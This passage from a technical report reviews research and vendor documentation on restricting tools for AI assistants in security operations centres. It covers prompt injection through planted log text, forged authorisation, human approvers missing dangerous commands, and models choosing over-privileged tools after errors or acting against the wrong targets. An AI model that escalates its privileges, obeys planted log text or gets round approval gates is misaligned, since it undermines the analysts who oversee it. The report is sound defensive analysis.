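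The second row shows that counting the tools removed can mislead. Keyword matching hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool each attacker wanted was still among those left.

Iyer and Babu then repeated the last comparison with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. For every model, attacks succeeded in 25% of trials under causal filtering and 0% under gating. They didn't run these models with all the tools visible, so the 100% figure applies only to the script.

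The zero and the 25% both follow from the design. No agent can use a tool that the software blocks, and the researchers had built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 attack tasks. It is still odd that seven models of very different strength gave identical results, each calling the attacker's tool every time it was visible, because models usually differ in how well they resist. This is probably because the models had to choose a tool at each step, where the service allowed this, and causal filtering left them very few to choose from. The hosted runs confirm that the filtering software works, but provide little evidence about how the models would behave in a product.

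The completion rate was harder to predict, since a gate could easily have blocked legitimate work. But completing legitimate work with the gate in place is easier in the benchmark than it would be in a SOC. The benchmark's tools always produce the facts in their contracts, while a SIEM search for a device may find nothing, or find two devices with the same name. Someone would also have to write and maintain the contracts, and a contract that leaves out an authorisation could expose a tool too early.

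The gate fails entirely if an attacker can forge authorisation. When the planted text could itself record that an action was authorised, attacks succeeded in 25% of trials, the same rate as with causal filtering. To prevent this, only trusted steps may create an authorisation, never a tool that copies outside text. In the benchmark, reading an email establishes approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu specify that the approval must come from verified metadata or the user's own action, but a real system could easily get this wrong. In a SOC, the record that an analyst confirmed an action should come from a button that only the analyst can press. If the software accepted a case note as proof, a misled assistant could authorise its own actions by writing one.

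### Models that choose the stronger tool

Even without an attack, an agent may use a more powerful tool when it has a narrow one that is suitable. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often this happens. Each of their 544 scenarios gave the model a task and six tools, three narrow and three with more access than the task required. Two other models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone.

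The first call to any narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool would have worked. The stronger tools worked the first time. Yang and colleagues counted a model as over-privileged if it used a stronger tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open models Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B had rates of 64.9% and 55.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Rates were among the highest on infrastructure tasks, which include cloud services and security operations. DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 46.4% on these tasks and GPT-5.2 reached 14.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had its highest rate in any category here, at 7.1%.

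Errors were a major trigger for using stronger tools. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after one narrow tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. The last group is less alarming than the first because a human engineer might also try another tool after two different ones had failed, but the measure doesn't distinguish between the groups. Still, the engineer would probably have retried the first tool, which was all the task required.

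A SOC assistant would face the same choice when a SIEM search times out. If it also has a shell, it may log in to the server and read the files directly. An attacker who can flood the logs might cause the timeout on purpose, although Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

They tried three ways to change the models' behaviour:

- **Ordinary safety training** did not reliably help. After training to refuse harmful requests, Ministral 8B chose stronger tools slightly less often (62.5% instead of 68.8%), but Qwen2.5 7B did so more often (60.7% instead of 50.4%). Both models had become far better at refusing harmful requests.
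- **Prompting** told the model to prefer the least access and to retry before moving to a stronger tool. This lowered the rate, but the effect weakened once narrow tools started to fail.
- **Training on tool choice** worked best. The researchers first showed the models good examples, then rewarded them for finishing with narrow tools and penalised them for moving to a stronger one too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

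Some of that last improvement may be specific to the test. The training scenarios were new, but their narrow tools failed once and then worked, as in the benchmark. A model could learn to retry once without learning much about privilege. The best of the three trained models still chose a stronger tool in 18.9% of scenarios.

An allowlist without the stronger tools would have cut the rate to zero for every model. The agents could still have completed their tasks, because Yang and colleagues had made sure that the narrow tools were enough. A SOC team has to check for itself that its narrow tools are enough, and it should have the application retry failed searches so that a brief fault doesn't end the investigation.

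### What log search alone can achieve

An assistant restricted to log search can still do much of an investigator's work. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this restriction. The researchers, several of them at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of logs from Microsoft's SIEM and related products. The agent can only send a database query or submit an answer.

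Each question starts with one alert and a few related details, and asks for a specific fact connected to another alert, such as the identifier of a compromised account. The agent has to query the tables to find out how they are organised. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains something from the path to the solution, with 0.4 for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. Because of this partial credit, an average score of 0.6 can mean that the agent answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly.

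The version published at a 2026 conference gives these averages over 589 questions:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.582 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |

The two leading models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well score higher. Better models alone roughly doubled the score, since every model had the same tools. Results also varied by type of attack. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on an email fraud and account takeover that included password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts), the incident most like the 3 a.m. sign-in. It scored 0.491 on a longer intrusion with several stages.

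In a further test, Wu and colleagues varied the limit on the number of turns. Scores rose steeply as the limit increased from 5 to 15, then levelled off between 15 and 25. The sample allowlist's limit of 20 searches per case therefore looks reasonable, at least for the older models they tested, while a limit of five would have lowered scores considerably.

GPT-4o's score also changed with the data it could search. It scored 0.260 with both raw logs and alerts, 0.213 without the alert tables, and 0.459 with only the alert tables. A narrower database can evidently help by removing irrelevant material. But the questions came from the alert tables, so the answers were always there. A SOC can't assume the same about a new attack, because an intruder who triggers no alert leaves evidence only in the raw logs.

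Much of the difficulty was in writing queries that worked. Across models, the share of successful queries correlated with the average score at 0.86. Saved queries would remove most of that difficulty, but they would also prevent some successful investigations. In one example, GPT-4o found a user in the sign-in log, then worked through two email logs to reach the account's identifier, although the reference solution needed only two steps. A set of saved queries for suspicious sign-ins might not include the email logs. The benchmark doesn't compare saved with free-form queries, so it is unknown how many successful investigations saved queries would prevent.

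The logs contained no planted instructions, and the assistants had to find facts, not judge whether an alert was real. A high score therefore shows that an assistant can find evidence with one tool, but not that it would judge an alert correctly or resist an attacker's cover story.

### Narrow tools or a few general ones

Some engineers would rather give an agent a few general tools, such as a query language or a shell, than dozens of narrow ones. None of the experiments above compares narrow tools with a shell for the same agent and security tasks, so the evidence for either approach is indirect.

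The best argument for general tools is that nobody can foresee everything an investigation will need. AgentDyn shows how much less an agent can do when someone wrongly predicts which tools it will need. In a SOC, an analyst who finds a suspicious script may have to decode it. Attackers can invent encodings faster than a team can write decoders, but a model that can run code can write its own decoder during the investigation.

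General tools also keep the tool list short. In ExCyTIn-Bench, one query tool covered 57 tables, some with more than a hundred columns. Replacing it with narrow tools might take dozens of them. Long lists have drawbacks. In Iyer and Babu's tests, describing all 100 tools at every step took about 22 times as much text as showing only the gated ones. Progent's trouble with large toolsets suggests that permissions are also harder to get right when there are many tools.

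The argument against a general tool is that all its functions are available on every alert, including those that need none of them. A team may add a shell for the one case in fifty that requires it, but the results from Yang and colleagues suggest that many models would also use it in other cases, especially after an error. As with free-form queries, the gateway then has to evaluate arbitrary programs.

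Part of this disagreement goes away if the team separates which queries or programs a tool accepts from what they can affect. ExCyTIn-Bench lets an agent run almost any query, but only on a copy of the logs in a separate database. Code execution can work the same way. The application could start a temporary machine for each case, copy in the relevant logs, and give it no network connection or credentials. The model could then run any program on that data. A hijacked assistant could still produce a false result, but it couldn't use the machine to disable an account or send the logs elsewhere unless it found a flaw in the isolation.

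Shavit's results are consistent with this, since exempting local reads recovered many blocked tasks without letting more harmful calls through. However, his tasks involved a user's own mail and files. A SOC's logs cover the whole company, so the team still has to choose which logs to copy.

General tools are harder to justify for making changes than for investigating. An investigator can't know in advance which question will matter, but a SOC usually knows which few changes it would want made overnight and can write a separate tool for each.

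## Response actions chosen from a closed list

An assistant without shell access can still help contain an attack by choosing from a short list of prepared actions that other software carries out. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built such a system, described in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. The model can choose from six actions: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance. It names an action and a target but never writes a command.

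### From a request to a firewall rule

To block the address behind the 3 a.m. sign-in, the assistant's model sends a request to a manager, which is ordinary software on a central server. The manager then instructs an endpoint agent, a small program on each machine that contains no language model, despite its name.

1. The manager groups related alerts into an incident and sends the model a summary with a redacted extract from the log.
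2. The model returns its reasoning, the action "block IP" and the address.
3. The manager checks that the action is on the list. A request to run a command would fail here.
4. The manager compares the address with a strict pattern. An address followed by a second command would fail.
5. The manager inserts the address into a template written for the machine's operating system.
6. The manager scans the finished command for programs outside a whitelist and for characters that could start another command.
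7. The endpoint agent runs the command, and the system records it along with the model's reasoning and the result.

With an invented template for Linux, the request would change like this:

```
Model's request:   block_ip   203.0.113.45
Template:          iptables -I INPUT -s {address} -j DROP
Command:           iptables -I INPUT -s 203.0.113.45 -j DROP
```

An attacker who misleads the model can influence the choice of action and target, but not the wording of the command. In manual mode, nothing runs until a person approves it.

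This protection depends on ordinary code checking the model's answer against the list. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system with a similar list: block an address, delete a file, kill a process, or do nothing. In that system, the language model checks its own answer against the list, so text that misleads the model when it chooses an action may also mislead it when it checks that choice.

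### What the live test covered

Koutidis and colleagues simulated three attacks on a machine connected to their system, using a small open model. The 54 alerts they injected led to 41 proposed actions:

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing against a server login | 26 | 36 address blocks, all with the right action and target |
| A program giving the attacker remote control | 14 | 1 request to kill a process, with a malformed target |
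| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks, although the scenario called for disabling the account |

When the model asked to kill a process, it had copied the target from the wrong field of the alert. According to the paper, the manager would have rejected this target because it didn't have the expected format. But a plausible process number from the wrong field would have passed the format check.

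The four address blocks were valid requests, so no format check would have stopped them. The paper counts this mistake as contained because the model stayed within the list. The list did prevent the mistake from becoming an arbitrary command, but the intruder would still have had a working account. The 3 a.m. sign-in poses the same problem, since someone with a stolen password can sign in from another address if one is blocked.

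All 41 actions awaited manual approval, and the system dispatched none of them. The test therefore provides evidence about what the model proposes, but not about whether the endpoint agents execute commands correctly, whether the blocks stop an attack or whether anyone can undo them. It also provides little evidence about resistance to planted instructions, because the paper mentions only one alert that contained one. The model still proposed the right block for that alert.

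### Screening the text before the model reads it

The system's other layer is a proxy that screens everything sent to the model and everything it returns. It uses NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding such checks to language-model applications. One check uses a model to look for injection attempts in the incoming text, and another searches the reply for personal data and internal network details.

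Koutidis and colleagues tested the proxy separately from the response actions, using 200 hostile texts written to look like log entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. The model detected 25.0% of the hostile texts on its own and 94.5% with the proxy. The proxy wrongly blocked one ordinary line (0.1%).

The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Text that passes the checks needs three model calls instead of one, and each takes far longer than the brief classification the model does alone. Six requests through the proxy would delay an investigation by almost a minute and a half. That is usually acceptable for a SOC alert but not for deciding whether to let someone log in. Putting a smaller model in front of the proxy cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

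The detection rate probably overstates the protection against a careful intruder. The hostile texts came from benchmarks of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules, and some were disguised with encodings or look-alike letters. An intruder who plants a username saying that an address belongs to the company VPN isn't asking the model to break any rule. Other detectors missed almost all the plausible false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs. The proxy also checks each request separately, so it isn't designed to catch instructions spread over several log lines.

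### Valid actions on the wrong target

A closed list limits which actions an assistant can take, but the assistant still chooses when and where to use them. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this choice in simulated intrusions that began with a phishing email and ended with attempted data theft. The agents could search logs and read emails and alerts, but they had no shell. To contain the attack, they could isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user.

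Each of four models handled 40 incidents:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

When the agents acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against innocent targets too. Depending on the model, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target. Planted text also influenced some actions. When the text fitted the investigation, agents used details found only in that text in 15% to 25% of cases. Obvious attempts to override their instructions rarely worked.

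These rates may not carry over to a real SOC. Barnes used a simulator with a limit of 15 steps, and the prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Barnes did not compare the models with human analysts, and newer models may show more restraint. That restraint would still have to come from the model or from further rules, because a closed list of actions does not prevent the model from choosing the wrong host.

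How bad a wrong target is depends on the action. Lenny Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security leaders, sorts an agent's actions into five classes:

- **Read:** the agent queries data, such as logs or mailboxes.
- **Write:** it makes a change that it can reverse in the same system without a saved copy.
- **Send:** it communicates with anyone outside the team.
- **Spend:** it commits money, credits or cloud quota.
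- **Delete:** it removes something or destroys a state that people can restore only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it.

Under this test, isolating a machine is a Write because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a process is a Delete, since restarting the program doesn't bring back the contents of its memory. Quarantining a file is also a Delete, because recovery depends on a saved copy that the security product eventually discards. Here is how the test applies to the list from Koutidis and colleagues:

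| Action | Class | What a valid request could do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block IP | Write | Cut off an office whose staff share one address |
| Disable user | Write | Lock out the payroll manager on payday |
| Kill process | Delete | Stop a database, or destroy the only evidence of how malware worked |
| Quarantine file | Delete | Remove a file that a live service needs |
| Delete file | Delete | Remove the log that recorded the intrusion |
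| Prepared script | Depends on the script | Anything the script's author allowed |

Half of the actions on the list are hard to undo. File deletion is a particular problem because intruders often want evidence deleted. A check for suspicious characters in file paths would allow the deletion of an authentication log, because its path contains none. A SOC can leave file deletion off the list and isolate the machine instead, which also preserves the evidence.

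Allowing scripts can reopen a closed list, because a script that accepts any command as its argument works as a shell. A script that only restarts one named service is about as narrow as any other action. Zeltser classifies scripts by their effects and recommends that a person inspect and approve each run if the team can't predict those effects.

### Limits on targets, rate and duration

To stop some wrong actions, the manager needs a list of assets that are too important to touch, which could include the company's DNS servers, its VPN gateway, the servers that check passwords, and the emergency administrator accounts. The manager would refuse any response action against them or send the request to a senior person. The list only helps if someone keeps it current, because a new payroll server gets no protection until someone adds it.

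*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a complementary approach that first runs each containment action in a simulated copy of the network, to catch side effects such as cutting off the only working DNS server. The accuracy of its predictions depends on how closely the copy matches the real network, including undocumented dependencies. *AgentSOC* (2026) uses thresholds for projected business impact, sending high-impact plans to analysts and allowing lower-risk ones to proceed automatically.

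Rate limits reduce the harm from repeated mistakes. The manager from Koutidis and colleagues caps the number of actions it handles in each cycle and has a cooldown for each combination of detection rule and target. The cooldown stops the system from repeating the same action on one account or address, but an attacker could still name a hundred different accounts, so the cap is also necessary. An attacker could use decoys to reach the cap before starting the real intrusion, so the system should alert a person when it reaches the cap instead of just dropping further requests.

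Being able to undo an action limits how long a mistake lasts. In SENTINEL-RL, the agent can act alone only when an action is reversible, and for each action it must supply an undo script that an analyst can run with one click. With a closed list, it is safer for engineers to write and test the undo commands in advance, since a model that chooses the wrong action could also get the reversal wrong. A temporary block can also expire by itself, but an intruder might wait for it to end, so an analyst should review the case before then.

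A disable-user entry for the sample allowlist could combine these limits. The numbers are illustrative:

```
disable_user
  account     from alert
  protected   administrators, service accounts, emergency accounts
  limits      1 account per case; 5 accounts per day
  cooldown    24 hours per account
  at limit    page the on-call analyst
  approval    on-call analyst, for this exact account
  undo        tested re-enable command; help desk may run it
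```

If the alert itself names the wrong account, these limits reduce the damage but don't correct the choice.

### How much the assistant may do alone

Zeltser recommends a separate autonomy level for each class of action in a workflow. His five levels are based on those used for self-driving cars:

| Level | Who acts |
|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does all the work |
| L1, Advisory | The AI recommends and a person acts |
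| L2, Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves each action |
| L3, Conditional | The AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions |
| L4, Independent | The AI acts and a person reviews afterwards |

The largest increase in authority is from L2 to L3, the first level at which the AI can act without approval for each action. Zeltser decides whether to allow this increase by weighing how much damage a wrong action could do and whether someone can undo it before the damage spreads. An assistant might therefore search logs at L4, disable users at L2 and have no permission to delete files.

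His sample entry for isolating machines starts at L2. An analyst approves each isolation, and the incident-response lead must approve isolating any server or more than five workstations. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the SOC may move to L3, but only for high-confidence detections and at most five workstations per incident. If there are two false isolations in a quarter, the SOC should return to L2 or stay there. The permission expires on a set date, and a change of model should reopen the decision.

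A good quarter is weaker evidence than it may seem, because perhaps no one tried to mislead the assistant during that time. Zeltser also advises keeping costly or irreversible actions at L2 or below when an agent reads untrusted content, or tightening the limits on those actions. This applies to nearly every SOC assistant, because the logs it reads include text written by outsiders.

US officials disagree about whether people can approve every step. At an October event in Washington reported by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could sustain this at every step because of cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred tools that do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Felipe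 Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal added that the people responsible for an agent need a "kill switch".

Phogat's position resembles L2, and Rojas's is closer to L3 or L4. For the 3 a.m. sign-in, L2 requires someone to be awake to approve the account's suspension, and the intruder keeps access until that approval is given. L3 would cut off the intruder sooner, but a false alarm could lock out an employee on a business trip. L2 is worth the delay only if the person approving the action can recognise a wrong action.

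### Whether approvers catch wrong proposals

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers used an AI coding assistant. Partway through each session, experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

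An automated check by a model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default in its own product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and an analyst responsible for a real network might read more carefully. The fall over time is still a concern for a SOC whose assistant asks for approval all day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each unnecessary request makes careless approval of a later one more likely.

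The approval screen also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge requests from an office assistant, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
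| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Better decisions also took longer. Reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 55 minutes with the last screen and 27 with the shortest. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of all requests were harmful. In a SOC, most proposals may be reasonable, so analysts could easily become less alert.

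For a block-IP request, a useful screen would show the exact address, who owns it, how many employees signed in from it last week and when the block will expire. The manager should take these facts from the company's records. If they come from the model's explanation, an attacker who has misled the model can mislead the analyst with the same text.

People also approve actions that go beyond the task but look helpful. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated personal assistant. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the ones nobody had requested. Another group could write standing rules in advance, but set 81% of those rules to "ask" and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up. These approval rates overstate the danger somewhat, because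 the unrequested actions included harmless ones such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. In a SOC, an unrequested action might be disabling a second account "as a precaution".

None of these experiments tested SOC analysts approving response actions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners and identified over-reliance on language models as a central concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider problem of automation bias, in which people rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. This bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

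The closest field evidence comes from an assistant that couldn't take response actions. Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university SOC and built an assistant with a fixed set of read-only functions (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). Analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. To let analysts check its evidence quickly, the assistant presented it in the format they already used, later with screenshots of the original pages. But the reuse rate doesn't show whether analysts checked the output or simply trusted it.

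A SOC can test whether its analysts properly review the actions they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve requests as a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how long people take to approve, how often they refuse, and whether they notice deliberately wrong proposals, which the system blocks from taking effect. For example, a SOC could occasionally replace the account in a disable-user request with an unrelated one. If the analyst on duty approves it within three seconds, the assistant is in practice operating at L4, regardless of its documented level.

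## What commercial security assistants are allowed to do

A SOC that buys its assistant's tools starts with the vendor's list, which varies greatly between vendors. Almost all of Microsoft's MCP tools for its SIEM only read data. Google's tools include more than twenty that make changes, such as closing cases, switching off log sources or running response actions in other products. Microsoft therefore limits an assistant mainly through the tools it offers, while Google leaves most of the limits to permissions the customer sets.

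The vendors' documentation shows which settings customers can configure but not which they have chosen, and a product with good controls may run with all of them switched off.

### Microsoft Sentinel's data-exploration tools

Microsoft's SIEM is called Sentinel. It can keep security data for up to twelve years in a long-term store called the data lake, and an assistant reaches that store through a group of tools called the data-exploration collection. As of June 2026, Microsoft listed twelve tools in it:

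- **Table search** finds the tables that match a description and returns their columns.
- **Log query** runs a query that the model has written in Kusto Query Language (KQL).
- **Workspace list** names the separate stores of logs that the caller can search.
- **Entity analysis** (three tools) has another AI system assess a user or a web address and return a verdict.
- **Graph tools** (six, in preview) show how users, machines and other assets connect.

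An earlier version of the page shows how the first two work together. Microsoft asked an agent to find the three users most at risk. The agent searched for relevant tables, found four, including the sign-in logs, and wrote a query that failed. It corrected the query, found the users and ran another query for details. An assistant investigating the 3 a.m. sign-in could use the same steps to find the failed attempts from the intruder's address.

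Entity analysis would save the assistant some of this work. The tool for users examines up to seven days of sign-in patterns and unusual behaviour, then returns a verdict. But if that verdict comes from a model that reads the same logs as the assistant, it is only partly independent, because planted text or a convincing cover story could mislead both. According to Microsoft's application card for the server, the tool has a quota of 500 runs a day, shared across the whole customer. A SOC with 500 alerts a day would use the full quota by analysing one user per alert, and an attacker could exhaust it sooner by triggering extra alerts.

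None of the twelve tools changes a log or an account, but some return information that would be very useful to an intruder if the assistant leaked it. One graph tool traces the paths from a given machine or account to the company's critical assets. Another finds the connections someone could use to move from one machine to another.

The graph tools were also added recently. The May 2026 version of the page listed six tools and the June version listed twelve. An assistant that accepts everything in the collection would have gained the new tools without anyone at the SOC choosing them, while one with a list of approved names would have kept the original six.

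### How much a Security Reader can read

To use the collection, a person or software account needs one of three Microsoft roles: Security Reader, Security Operator or Security Administrator. Entity analysis requires another role because it consumes paid computing units. Security Reader grants the least access of the three, so it seems like a natural choice for an assistant.

The role can still read every workspace in the data lake, according to Microsoft's guide to Sentinel permissions. If the company collects the data, the search tool's supported tables include email tracking, GitHub audit records, Salesforce events and password manager activity, but a phishing investigation needs few of these.

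Microsoft lets administrators limit a user's read access to a single workspace or certain tables. But the MCP tools require at least the Security Reader role, and permissions from multiple roles add up, so also giving the assistant a narrower role does not reduce its access. Together, the two pages imply that the minimum role for using the tools is too broad for a SOC that wants its assistant to see only the sign-in and firewall logs.

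The log-query tool has an optional argument that restricts a query to one workspace. The model fills in this argument, so it can also leave it out. Customers could run their own gateway to set the workspace on every call and restrict which tables a query may name.

Microsoft's application card describes the tools as limiting the attack surface because they work only with security data. This does prevent a misled assistant from using them to administer the company's cloud, but security data is also sensitive, and in this product it can include years of records from most of the company's systems. The evaluations described in the card check that the tools run correctly and that typical investigations work from start to finish. They don't measure how an assistant behaves when the logs contain planted instructions.

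### Triage tools and saved queries

Sentinel's triage collection is meant for working through alerts. A June 2026 copy of Microsoft's page on it lists 27 tools, which retrieve incidents and alerts, look up files, addresses, machines and users, and run hunting queries that the model writes. All 27 only read data, although trade coverage such as Petri's *Microsoft Sentinel MCP Server Now Supports AI-Powered Threat Response Tools* may suggest that they respond to attacks. For instance, an assistant can list the repair tasks on a machine and check their progress, but the collection has no tool to start one.

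Microsoft instead lets each caller use whichever triage tools in this collection their existing permissions allow. A junior analyst's assistant may therefore have less access than a senior analyst's, even though both connect to the same server. For now, the difference affects only what each assistant can read. If Microsoft added a tool for isolating machines under the same rule, the assistants of all analysts permitted to isolate machines could gain that ability at once.

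The third option is for a security team to build custom tools by writing a KQL query, checking that it returns the right data and saving it as a tool. Microsoft requires Security Operator or a stronger role to create, change or delete such a tool, but only Security Reader or Global Reader to run it. An assistant with only a reader role can therefore run a saved query but not change it.

Saved queries are a practical way to avoid the risks of free-form queries, provided that the team also withholds the free-form tools. The Security Reader role gives access to both kinds of tool. If the assistant also connects to the data-exploration collection, the saved queries are only a more convenient way to reach data it could already access.

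A team can choose which tools an assistant can use in the application that runs it. In Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI product for security teams, a person building an agent picks individual Sentinel tools from a catalogue. For custom tools, Microsoft provides a configuration file that names the ones to include. These choices apply only to the agent being built and don't stop the same account from using other tools through a different application.

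A customer has to contact Microsoft support to end all its access to the Sentinel MCP tools. During an attack, disconnecting the assistant or removing its role would be quicker.

Sentinel also has a tool collection for building new agents from a plain-language description. Microsoft intends it for engineers who automate investigations. An assistant that handles alerts doesn't need it, and a SOC should leave it off the allowlist, because an attacker who misled the assistant could get it to draft another agent with tools the attacker chose.

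A post on Microsoft's community site describes a much smaller server for Sentinel that readers can build themselves. It has six tools: two for incidents, one each for an incident's alerts and entities, one for queries, and one for adding comments. The comment tool drafts a comment and writes it to the incident only after a person approves it. The server is close to the six-tool assistant used as an example in this report, but the server's query tool still accepts KQL.

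### Google's tools for changing the SIEM

Google Security Operations, or Google SecOps, combines a SIEM with software for automating responses. Its MCP server offers the same kinds of searches and lookups as Microsoft's, but the August 2026 version of Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* also lists many tools that write:

| What the tools change | Examples | What a misled assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
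| Cases and alerts | `execute_bulk_close_case`, `update_security_alert` | Close the 3 a.m. case as "not malicious" |
| Detection | `create_rule`, `update_reference_list`, `delete_data_table_row` | Add the intruder's address to a list of trusted networks |
| Incoming logs | `disable_feed`, `delete_feed`, `deactivate_parser`, `import_logs` | Stop the sign-in logs from arriving, or add false ones |
| Other security products | `execute_manual_action` | Isolate the payroll server |

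The tools for incoming logs are the most worrying for a SOC because they can cause it to miss attacks. A feed brings logs into the SIEM, and a parser turns them into searchable fields. If the assistant disables the feed that carries sign-in records, the rules that depend on those records have nothing to match, and analysts may take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. Google SecOps can re-enable a disabled feed, but deleting one is permanent.

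Some of these tools are easy to misuse by accident, even without an attacker. `update_reference_list` replaces all the old entries in a list with the new ones it is given. An assistant asked to add one office's address to the list of trusted networks could therefore erase every other address on it, unless it first fetched the list and sent back the full list with the new address added.

A team that doesn't want the assistant to close any cases or alerts has to withhold three tools. Google names `execute_bulk_close_case` as the only tool that can set a case's status to closed (`update_case` can't). But `update_case_alert` can close any alert in a case except the last open one, and `update_security_alert` can close an alert in the SIEM with the verdict "false positive".

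It also has to withhold `execute_manual_action`, the least predictable tool on the list. This tool runs actions from whatever other products the company has connected, such as blocking an address on a firewall or isolating a machine, and it can also run scripts. One of Google's examples uses it to add a comment to a case, so removing the separate comment tool alone would not stop the assistant from writing comments.

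This tool's description encourages the model to look for more capabilities. When a user requests an unfamiliar action, the model must follow the instruction "do not say that you can't do it" and first search the connected products for a suitable action. This helps an analyst with an unusual request, but it is a poor instruction for an assistant that reads text written by attackers, especially since Yang and colleagues found that many models already choose more powerful tools than they need.

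Google is more cautious with some other tools. It warns that one tool, which describes threats to help with writing detection rules, returns language model output that needs strict validation or human review. Otherwise, Google says, malicious input could create defensive blind spots. A detection engineer is also meant to review the rules that another tool drafts. An assistant with `create_rule` could skip that review, because the warning is only text and the server cannot check whether anyone has read the draft.

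### Google's default setup

Google Cloud's *Configure MCP*, which reflects the July 2026 version of the protocol, lists three roles for using the server. One permits MCP tool calls, and the other two are administrator roles for the SIEM's API and its response software. A customer who follows the main instructions therefore gives the assistant far more authority than triage requires, although the document also lists custom roles with fewer permissions as an option.

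The server has one OAuth scope of its own, which grants access to "read and modify data". A scope limits what an application may do with the access that a user or account gives it. Google offers no read-only scope for the server, so a customer who wants read-only access must enforce it through roles or policies. Google's sample configuration for its Antigravity coding tool requests a wider scope, which covers Google Cloud services in general.

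Enabling the SecOps API now also turns on the server. In early 2026, turning it on took a separate command. Callers still need permission to make tool calls, but a team can no longer assume the server is off just because nobody remembers turning it on.

One of the two sample uses on the setup page is a request to create a detection rule for successful sign-ins from outside the United States. In the sample response, the server has created the rule, with no approval step shown. The rule is harmless and might have caught the 3 a.m. intruder, but the example presents a change to the company's detection as an ordinary request.

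Google also offers Model Armor, an optional service that screens tool calls and their results for malicious content. If a customer turns on its logging, the service records the full content of each request, which may include the sensitive data that the SOC wanted to protect.

### Blocking individual tools at Google

Google gives customers precise controls for reducing this access. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, as it stood in August 2026, the caller needs both permission to make MCP tool calls and permission to perform the underlying operation for each call.

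The customer can attach conditions to the first permission. An "allow" policy can name the services and tools that an account may use. A "deny" policy can use the same names, as well as the identity of the application and a label stating whether a tool only reads. For the example assistant, an allow policy might look like this in simplified form:

```
GRANT   permission to make MCP tool calls
TO      soc-assistant
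IF      service is Google SecOps
AND     tool is one of:
          get_case, list_case_alerts, udm_search,
          summarize_entity, create_case_comment
```

This is a true allowlist, because any tool that Google adds later stays unavailable. The allowlist works only if the account doesn't have a second, unconditional grant, perhaps through a group. A deny policy is safer in that respect because it overrides other grants.

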